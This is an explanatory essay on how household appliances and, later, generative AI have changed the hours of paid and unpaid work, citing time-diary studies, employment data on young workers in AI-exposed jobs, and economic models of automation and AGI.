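A fall in paid hours gives people more free time only if they don't fill the time with unpaid work. Work can move between the market and the home. In the early twentieth century, many American families employed a laundress or sent their washing to a steam laundry. When a family bought a washing machine and did its own laundry, paid hours fell and unpaid hours rose. Later, much of the movement was from the home to the market. If a woman takes a 30-hour job and cuts her housework from 50 hours a week to 25, her paid work rises by 30 hours but her total work rises by only 5.

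GDP leaves out most unpaid household work, so researchers track these shifts with time diaries.

### What a time diary records

In a typical time-use survey, people fill in a diary of everything they did on one day and when each activity began and ended. Researchers sort the activities into categories and average the time spent on each over many people and days. Each diary has to add up to 24 hours, so someone who overstates the time spent cooking must understate the time spent on something else. In *A Century of Work and Leisure*, Ramey and Francis (2009) reconstructed how Americans spent their time from 1900 to 2005. They relied mainly on diaries for housework because research has found them the most accurate source.

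The results depend on what counts as work. To classify a task, Ramey and Francis asked whether a household could pay somebody else to do it, as Margaret Reid had suggested, whether it was necessary to maintain a standard of living, and how much people enjoyed it. In a 1985 survey, Americans rated their enjoyment of paid work at 7 out of 10, cooking at 6.6, childcare in general at 6.4, laundry at 4.8 and playing with their children at 8.8. Ramey and Francis therefore classed most childcare as work, but playing with or talking to children as leisure. By this rule, a father who spends ten hours a week with his children and plays with them for six does four hours of unpaid work, compared with ten if all childcare counted.

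People often do two things at once, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only the main activity in its figures. If a parent cooks for an hour while watching a toddler, the hour counts as cooking and not as childcare. Reading while the washing machine runs counts as leisure, even if the person has to stay at home until it finishes.

### Cowan's case against the labour-saving appliance

The American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances made each task lighter but left housewives working about as long as before. Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, studied middle-class homes in the 1920s. The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a quarter in 1917 to four-fifths in 1930. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford workers, 98 had an electric iron and 49 had a washing machine. But housewives had to stand by the early washing machines to start and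 stop them, add soap and feed the clothes through a wringer.

Cowan's *More Work For Mother* (1985) extended the argument back to colonial times. *Less Work For Mother?*, a version published in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, reports that full-time housewives did 50 to 60 hours of housework a week both early in the twentieth century and around 1980. Women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours.

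One reason was rising standards. Families who had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week. They changed both sheets instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear every day. By the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

Households also lost helpers. By the essay's figures, the number of domestic servants per thousand American households fell from about 91 in 1910 to 58 in 1920. Housewives with vacuum cleaners were often doing work that maids had done with brooms. Cowan argued that machines also replaced chores done by husbands and children. Ramey and Francis estimate that men aged 25 to 54 did less than four hours of housework a week even in 1900, so husbands' help can't have been a large part of the total by then, at least off the farm.

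Cars added new work. Grocers and bakers stopped delivering, doctors stopped visiting, and mothers drove their children to places the children had once walked to. According to an expert the essay quotes, women spent less than two hours a week travelling and shopping in the 1920s, and about a full working day a week by 1974.

These hours cover only the housewife's share of the labour that went into running a home. Suppose a maid used to spend ten hours a week sweeping a house, and its owner now does the job in four with a vacuum cleaner. The owner's housework has risen by four hours, but the house takes six hours less labour. Cowan's evidence is therefore compatible with machines saving a lot of labour, if families used the saving to do without servants or to live in cleaner homes.

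### A model in which machines release women for paid work

Economists have given appliances a much larger role. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) describe a test in 1945–46 in which the American rural electrification authority timed farm wives doing laundry. Mrs Verett took about 8½ hours to wash and iron 38 pounds of clothes with her old equipment, and 2 hours 26 minutes with an electric washer, dryer and iron and a new water heater. She also walked about a tenth as far with the new equipment. At that speed she could wash and iron three and a half times as much in the original 8½ hours.

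In the model, a household's home-made goods, *n*, such as meals and clean clothes, depend on its equipment, *d*, its hours of housework, *h*, and how much each hour achieves, ζ:

n = min(d, ζh)

Whichever of equipment and labour is scarcer limits the result. The couple choose when to buy new equipment and whether the wife takes a job, to get as much satisfaction over their lives as they can. Their satisfaction in each period is:

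μ ln m + ν ln n + (1 − μ − ν) ln l

Here *m* is what they buy, *l* is their free time, and μ and ν are the weights they give to bought and home-made goods. The logarithms (ln) mean that proportional changes matter, so doubling free time from 20 hours to 40 adds as much satisfaction as doubling it from 50 to 100.

Suppose a couple have 200 waking hours a week between them. The husband works 40 hours for pay, housework takes 60, and they have 100 hours free. If the wife takes a 40-hour job at 60 per cent of his wage, their spending rises 1.6 times, but their free time shrinks to 60 hours, which is a fall by a factor of 1.67. If they value bought goods and free time equally, the job isn't worth taking. Machines then cut the housework to 20 hours. The job now reduces their free time from 140 hours to 100, a factor of only 1.4, so she takes it. (This leaves out the price of the machines.)

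Better pay alone might not have been enough. American women earned about half as much as men in 1890 and 60 per cent as much in 1970. In the example, that rise would not change the couple's decision if housework still took 60 hours.

When Greenwood and colleagues simulated the twentieth century with falling appliance prices and a narrowing gender pay gap, the share of women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points. Better household technology alone accounted for 28 points, and the narrowing pay gap alone accounted for 10. The other 13 came from the two together, because women responded more to better pay once they had the machines.

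The simulation shows that appliances could have had a large effect, but it assumes that they save time and doesn't test this. In the main version, each technology requires a fixed number of hours, so a couple can't use the time saved to wash ten times as many clothes, which is what Cowan thinks happened. In a version with adjustable housework, household technology still accounts for slightly more than half of the observed rise in women's participation in paid work. Both versions leave out changes in social norms and the growth of jobs that need less physical strength, though Greenwood and colleagues accept that these may have mattered.

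Cowan agreed that technology made it easier for married women to take jobs, but thought most did so because they needed the money. She partly credited medicine with making it easier. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles might need a month of nursing and a patient with pneumonia six months in bed, which made it dangerous for a mother to be away all day.

### Housework since 1900

In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek argued that time spent on housework had barely changed since 1926. Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson replied that women's routine housework fell significantly between 1965 and 1985. Both claims may be right because they cover different periods.

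They can also both be right if more women take jobs. Suppose full-time housewives do 55 hours of unpaid work a week and employed women do 35. If the share of women with jobs rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the average falls from 51 hours to 43, even though neither group does less.

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old diary studies of particular groups to modern surveys. She adjusted the early estimates for housewives to account for education and the number and ages of children, so that the estimates would be more representative of the whole country. Ramey and Francis combined these estimates with figures for paid work. The table gives average weekly hours for Americans aged 25 to 54, including people without jobs.

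| Ages 25–54 | 1900 | 1960 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, paid work | 7.9 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Women, unpaid work | 50.4 | 42.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |
| Women, total | 58.3 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 57.2 |
| Men, paid work | 49.4 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Men, unpaid work | 3.7 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Men, total | 53.1 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 54.1 |

Between 1920 and 1960, when most of the big appliances reached American homes, women's unpaid work fell by an average of only five hours a week. It fell by another ten between 1960 and 1980, as more women took jobs. Cowan and Vanek therefore seem to be right that the machines did not shorten housework much at first. But the machines may still have contributed to the later fall, since many families bought them late and women may have needed time to find jobs.

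Greenwood and colleagues cite a much steeper fall, from 58 hours a week per household in 1900 to 18 in 1975, but that series covers only meals, laundry and cleaning. *Housework now takes much less time*, a study of rural American women over 85 years, finds that increases in childcare and shopping partly offset the decline in cooking and cleaning. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, links the extra shopping to longer drives to bigger stores, and the extra childcare to higher expectations of parents.

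The latest American figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), are for 2025 and cover everyone aged 15 and over, so they aren't comparable with the table. Women averaged 2.38 hours a day on household activities such as cooking and cleaning, and men 1.58. Women averaged 2.84 hours on paid work and related activities, and men 3.82. Caring for household members is a separate category. The Bureau's *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of women provided such care on an average day, averaging 2.5 hours, as did 19 per cent of men, averaging 1.9 hours. With care averaged over everyone, the three categories total about 5.8 hours a day for both sexes, excluding shopping.

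Although the averages are equal, the differences between men and women are large at the ages when people have young children. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, women spent 1.11 hours a day caring for household members and men spent 0.47, according to WIA Report's *Federal Report Reveals Significant Gender Differences in How Americans Spend Their Day*.

### Homes with and without the machines

A fall in housework while appliances spread doesn't prove that the appliances caused it. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) complained that nobody in the dispute over Vanek's claim had data on which appliances each household owned. They used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. They found that owning an appliance was rarely associated with less unpaid work for women, and that some appliances were associated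 with more.

Gershuny objected in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that comparing households at one date does not show change over time. Suppose a family of five buys a dishwasher and its housework falls from 40 hours a week to 36, while a couple without one does 20. The home with the dishwasher has 16 more hours of housework than the other, even though the dishwasher saved four hours.

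People who cook a lot have more reason to buy a dishwasher. Researchers can compare families of the same size, but they can't easily observe how much a family cares about clean plates. The Australian result is therefore weak evidence that machines create work, though it is good evidence that buying them doesn't guarantee short hours of housework.

### Total work, paid and unpaid

Americans aged 25 to 54 did 55.6 hours of paid and unpaid work a week in both 1900 and 2005. The total fell to about 51 hours by 1980 and then rose again. Over the century, women's total fell by about an hour and men's rose by about the same amount. Women did more than men at each date in the table, and *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, from Economist Writing Every Day, extends the series to 2023 with the same result.

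For everyone aged 14 and over, total work fell from 50.5 hours a week to 45.2. But people also spent more time at school, which Ramey and Francis don't count as leisure. They estimate that leisure rose by 3.7 hours a week, or 10 per cent, while output per hour rose about ninefold. People over 65 gained the most leisure, at 14 hours a week.

The early figures are uncertain, especially for employed women and for teenage girls who were neither at school nor at work. Ramey and Francis used a set of extreme assumptions that lowered their estimate of leisure in the first two decades by three hours a week, and they note that other assumptions could raise it by at least two. The gain in weekly leisure over the century could therefore be anywhere from under two hours to nearly seven.

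Other estimates show a better record since the 1960s. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, found that between 1965 and 2003 men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week because they did less paid work, and women gained four to eight because they did less housework. Postrel, in *The Work You Do When You're Not at Work*, reports that even the narrowest definition of leisure, which covers only entertainment, socialising, relaxing and active recreation, gives a gain of 5.1 hours a week, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks a year.

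Ramey and Francis find a somewhat smaller gain in leisure for the same ages and years. They count most childcare as work, use different data on paid hours, and don't count meal breaks as work in the early surveys. Total work has probably fallen since 1965 for adults as a whole, but mid-career parents may have gained little or no leisure.

### Machines, smaller families and bought services

Smaller families could also explain the fall in women's housework. The study of rural women tested this by matching more than 93 per cent of the original diarists from the 1920s and 1930s to their census records, which list who lived in each household. It then used a decomposition to separate changes in the kinds of women sampled from changes in what similar women did.

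Suppose that women with small children once did 70 hours of housework a week, other women did 50, and half of women had small children. The average was 60. Suppose that now the figures are 45 and 25, and only a fifth of women have small children, so the average is 29. If only the share with small children had changed, the average would have fallen to 54. The change in that share therefore explains 6 of the 31 hours, and the other 25 come from women in both groups doing less housework.

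In the real data, too, most of the change came from similar women using their time differently, not from smaller families or more paid work. The study attributes this partly to labour-saving technology. But it also includes the effects of ready-made clothes, bought meals and husbands who cook, which the method can't separate from the effect of better appliances.

Between 1900 and 2005, women aged 25 to 54 cut their unpaid work by 19 hours a week, while men of the same age increased theirs by nearly 14. Averaged over both sexes, unpaid work in this age group fell by less than two hours a week. Machines and bought services must have saved more time than that, because families also kept their clothes cleaner and had larger homes to look after.

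Bought meals and paid care reduce unpaid work partly by shifting it to paid workers. If a restaurant spends 20 minutes of labour on a dinner that would have taken a family an hour to make, unpaid work falls by 60 minutes and total work by 40. A nursery where one worker looks after four children from different families can replace four hours of parents' time with one hour of paid work, without any new machine. But parents at home often look after a child while doing something else, so the nursery may free less than four hours of their time.

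## What artificial intelligence has done so far to the amount of work

Household machines shortened individual chores long before they shortened the housewife's week, and artificial intelligence (AI) may do something similar to paid work. Millions of people have used generative AI in their jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This software produces text, computer code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. Its effect on the amount of work depends on whether it cuts the time a task takes, whether the people who use it then work fewer hours, and whether employers as a whole want fewer hours of labour.

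Suppose eight analysts each work 40 hours a week and spend ten of those hours writing reports. If AI halves the writing time, it frees 40 hours a week across the team. With the same saving per report, the analysts could each work five hours less a week, the employer could dismiss one of them, or all eight could keep their hours and produce more.

### Time saved on a task

In an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in 2023, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40 per cent. The saving over a whole working week is much smaller, because most jobs include a lot of other work. When the American economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed workers in November 2024, those who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4 per cent of their hours, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including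 those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4 per cent, or about 34 minutes.

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, an American research group that evaluates AI, timed sixteen experienced programmers with and without AI tools. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with savings that workers report themselves.

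The share of employed American adults who use AI for their job rose from 33 per cent in mid-2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a tracker by Bick and his co-authors that Esposito and Zhang (2026) cite in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. If all these users saved 5.4 per cent of their working time, the saving would be 2.4 per cent of all hours worked, roughly the usual annual rise in output per hour at American businesses.

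Use of generative AI varies greatly between industries. In Canada, 65.6 per cent of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used it in the year to March 2026, compared with 16.3 per cent in hotels and restaurants (Liang, 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*). Even frequent users may not use it for much of the day. When researchers in Montreal asked 26 young professionals to log their use of AI for a week, it generally accounted for only a small part of a day's tasks (LaSalle, 2026, *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?*).

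Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on which firms the survey covers and what counts as use. By October 2026, 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used AI. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, counting experiments as use. Only 31 per cent of the French users said they had already seen productivity gains.

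### Hours and pay of the people who use it

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of Danish workers with official records of pay and hours. Users said that AI chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time, but the records show no effect on earnings or hours. According to Esposito and Zhang, the study can rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after people began using the technology. In a 37-hour week, 3 per cent is about 67 minutes and 2 per cent is about 44 minutes. If the workers' reports are accurate, at least a third of the time saved did not shorten their recorded week, and the best estimate is that none of it did. The records can't show whether workers used that time to do more work, do better work or work at an easier pace.

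*AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Wei Jiang and co-authors, uses American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and spent less time on leisure and socialising. Their explanation resembles the substitution effect, because AI makes each hour of work, such as a financial analyst's, more valuable to the worker or the employer. AI can also make it easier to monitor staff. The link between AI exposure and longer hours was stronger where competition left workers with little bargaining power, so that customers or firms received most of the gain.

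These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. The Danish study compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, while the American one compares occupations by how far AI could affect them, whether or not their workers use it. Diaries also include email answered at home in the evening, which official records may miss. But most of the American diaries are from before ChatGPT, and workloads in the exposed occupations may have grown for other reasons. The Danish results are therefore better evidence about chatbots. Neither study suggests that chatbot users have begun to work shorter weeks.

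Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, would expect this. He cites his own 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, in which 45 per cent thought they could finish their work in five hours a day if nobody interrupted them, yet many of them worked more than 40 hours a week. The survey records opinions, but it suggests that being able to finish sooner is not enough to shorten the working day. Schawbel also quotes the head of a company that rents out office space, who expects firms to fill any time that AI frees with new tasks. That company has an interest in people going to the office.

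### Total employment and young workers

The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

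The 19 per cent is the gap in employment growth between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement*, summarising the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that since November 2022 employment at these ages has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing 89 by 110 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 per cent, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Some of those jobs may have gone to people who would otherwise have taken exposed ones. If each group started with 100 young workers and ten moved from the more exposed group to the less exposed one, the gap would be 18 per cent (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82), although nobody had lost a job.

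The gap grew mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

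AI may not be the cause of the gap. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates the wide use of generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on the exact method. For these reasons, they describe their results as patterns rather than estimates of what AI has done.

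The Canadian evidence is mixed. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in others. They could not tell whether recent trends reflect AI, the recovery from the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense reported a later Statistics Canada study of young people's hiring under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots appeared, regardless of the job's exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while workers in both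 groups of occupations have left or lost jobs at similar rates.

In France, a Banque de France study of October 2026 found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. In Britain, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, examined 283,484 civil service vacancies. They measured exposure by asking eight AI models how much of each task current AI could do, and compared job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. In the second year after the release, departments advertised about 10 per cent fewer posts in a given profession and grade for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The study has no data on which offices used AI, so it can't show that AI caused the fall.

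Employers' expectations are also hard to interpret. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a euro area survey, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Both findings can be true if growing firms adopt AI sooner, or if firms that use AI take customers from their rivals, as French manufacturers with robots did.

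These studies provide fairly consistent evidence that young people have found it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, although the Canadian results are a partial exception. They provide little evidence that total employment has fallen. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, because firms still make only modest use of AI and too little time has passed.

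### Why payrolls might not show an effect yet

Esposito and Zhang think automation removes work from established firms quickly, while new firms create work slowly. Both work for micro1, an AI company that recruits people to produce and check training data for AI models. Their employer therefore has an interest in the idea that AI creates work.

As computers spread between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded in or after 1978 grew to provide 42 per cent of all payroll jobs. Part of this contrast comes from the grouping itself, because older firms can close but no new ones can join their group. Comparing industries is a better test. By 1982, industries more exposed to automation patents had clearly lost more jobs at established firms. New firms in those industries seem to have made up some of the loss by 1998, but the estimates are too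 imprecise to be sure.

Their model then describes how firms respond when AI gets cheaper. Firms choose the cheaper method, as in the task model, but the cost of AI includes human checking as well as computing. Suppose a person takes an hour to do a task, at a labour cost of £20. If AI needs £3 of computing and 15 minutes of checking, it costs £8, so the firm uses it. If the checking takes 55 minutes, AI costs £21.33, and the firm leaves the task to a person.

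An established firm can save labour with AI at once, but it needs time to find customers for the extra output. New businesses take longer still, because their founders do much of the early work themselves before hiring. Paid hours therefore fall first and recover later. In the simulations, AI gets 50 per cent more out of each unit of computing, and starting a new project takes less effort.

| Simulation | Largest fall in paid hours | Recovery after | Change after 15 years |
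|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden gain, firms expand at once | 0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
| Sudden gain, firms expand gradually | 4.6% | 3.0 years | +0.32% |
| Gain spread over seven years, firms expand gradually | 0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

In a country with 100 million full-time jobs, the sudden gain would remove the equivalent of 4.6 million jobs if firms expand gradually. The same gain spread over seven years would remove 230,000, because new work arrives while the old work is still disappearing.

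Whether hours end up higher or lower depends on the income effect. In the main version of the model, a 1 per cent rise in consumption leads people to offer about 0.3 per cent fewer hours at a given wage. When Esposito and Zhang remove this effect from the version in which firms expand at once, hours are 2.3 per cent higher after fifteen years. When they strengthen it, hours are 0.6 per cent lower, although people consume more. Estimates of the effect from lottery winners vary widely. For each extra unit of unearned income, Swedish winners earned about 0.1 units less from work, and American winners about 0.5 units less.

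The model also lets wages adjust freely. In the sudden case with gradual expansion, real wages fall by 9 per cent at once, which encourages firms to keep more people on. Employers rarely cut pay that fast, so an actual shock of this kind could reduce hours by more than the model predicts.

Esposito and Zhang looked for these effects in the payrolls of 72 American industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI language models, established workplaces lost an extra 1.1 per cent of 2019 employment. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. New workplaces in exposed industries did no extra hiring. A sudden shock of the simulated size would have shown up in total employment, so the data are evidence against one. But if the gain is spreading slowly, the model predicts payrolls very close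 to what they would be if AI had no effect, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that payroll data can't yet distinguish the two.

Payroll figures may also miss some new work. Studies find that people started 10 to 20 per cent more firms in industries where AI is useful for starting a business. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, more than the net gain of 0.89 million private payroll jobs. But most such businesses are part-time, and the count doesn't show how many AI helped create.

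### A simulation of where freed hours could go

An organisation can also find new work for the staff it already has. Ledingham and colleagues explored this by having an AI model redesign British civil service teams that they had reconstructed from job advertisements. The model removed one post from each team and classified which of the remaining tasks AI could take over. It then regrouped the other tasks into new roles and filled the spare time with work it classed as still needing a person. The table shows the results for the 80 teams where this produced a workable structure.

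| | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Original work | 46,472 |
| Work that left with the removed posts | −2,347 |
| Work the model gave to AI | −4,278 |
| Work remaining | 39,847 |
| Work only people could do, added by the model | +3,369 |
| Total after the redesign | 43,216 |

The remaining staff could work 43,512 hours, which left 3,665 hours spare before the model added any work. Its 541 additions filled 92 per cent of those spare hours. Of the additions, 39 per cent involved checking automated output or handling cases that the automation couldn't resolve, and another 15 per cent involved maintaining relationships. If checking and handling unresolved cases also took 39 per cent of the added hours, they would take about 1,300 hours a week, nearly a third of the hours the model had assigned to AI.

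A model proposed all of this, and no civil servants changed their work. The researchers had also told the model to look for ways to fill the spare time, so the 92 per cent figure is weak evidence of how much work needed doing. Ledingham and colleagues point out that it shows one can think of plausible work for people to do, not that the work would exist or that anyone would value it.

A second exercise gives a reason to doubt that all such additions would be necessary. The researchers had a model redesign 10,000 single roles without telling it to avoid work that AI could do. It filled much of the freed time with trackers, regular summaries and quality checks. On average, these additions were easier to automate than the tasks the roles had kept. Graeber might have called some of them box ticking. But if the AI makes mistakes that matter, checking is part of the labour needed to produce a correct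 result, and anyone measuring the time AI saves should subtract the time spent checking.

### The case that this time is different

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people. The strongest argument that AI could end this pattern is about machines that could do everything people do at work, often called artificial general intelligence. The flat employment figures so far can't show whether such machines would leave enough work for people, because workplaces don't use them yet.

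In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computing needed to do them. As computing gets cheaper, machines take on more complex tasks. If enough harder tasks always remain, people keep finding work and wages may rise for ever. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers move into the remaining tasks faster than new equipment raises demand for their labour.

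In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, one of the economists behind the task model, separates two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, which presumably includes producing energy, is essential to continued growth. The economy could still grow without supplementary work, which perhaps includes live theatre. In his model, as computing expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages there approach the value of the computing that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

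Labour's share can shrink without pay falling. If it fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent while output grew a hundredfold, the total wage bill would still rise by two-thirds. But essential goods would require no human labour, so even if many people still had jobs, that would not be evidence that their work was necessary for those goods.

One reply is that bottlenecks will last. Suppose a building survey takes 40 hours, with 30 spent on analysis and writing and ten on site visits. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the survey takes 13 hours. Even if they took no time, the site visits would still take ten hours, so output per hour could at most quadruple. This is a good reason to expect that automating most of a job will save less labour than enthusiasts hope, but it doesn't refute Restrepo, who assumes that machines can eventually make the visits too.

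The eight models in Ledingham and colleagues' study estimated that AI could do about 36 per cent of the average civil service role. Older versions of two of the models scored a sample of the same tasks about ten percentage points lower. These figures are the models' estimates, not tests of what AI can do, but they suggest that any list of tasks only people can do may soon be out of date.

Some customers may also prefer a person even when a machine does the job as well. Parents may want a human carer for a small child, and concert-goers may want to watch somebody play. Restrepo's category of supplementary work can include such jobs. Their number would depend on how much extra people will pay for a human, and on whether those who want these services have an income to pay with.

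Slow adoption gives workers and employers time to adjust. Eight years after the first long-distance power line from Niagara Falls opened in 1896, electric motors supplied only a tenth of the power in American factories. Generative AI has spread faster among workers than computers did. Seven years after an early usable product appeared, 45 per cent of employed Americans used generative AI for their job, compared with 25 per cent for computers at the same stage. Businesses have been slower to adopt it than their workers. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, when the gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a twentieth as much as when it comes all at once. But slow adoption only delays the outcome that Korinek, Suh and Restrepo describe, unless new tasks for people keep appearing in the meantime.

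The American economist Dean Baker argues that a society can respond to higher productivity by working less. He stresses in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* (2026) that working hours are not fixed. In an earlier column, he wrote that the fear of AI taking all the jobs presupposes an enormous rise in productivity, which is nothing new: "We have long known how to deal with it; we shorten work hours." The economist Alex Tabarrok also expects shorter hours and longer retirement, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI may mean 3-day workweek, not unemployment surge*.

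The long decline in hours since 1870 shows that Baker's remedy is possible, but the remedy doesn't happen automatically. An employer who can produce the same output with half the staff has no obvious reason to keep everyone on half the hours at full pay, which is why unions and laws mattered so much to earlier reductions. The remedy also works best while wages are good. If wages fell towards the low cost of computing, a twenty-hour week would pay very little, and most people would need an income from something other than work, such as a share in the machines or a payment from the state.
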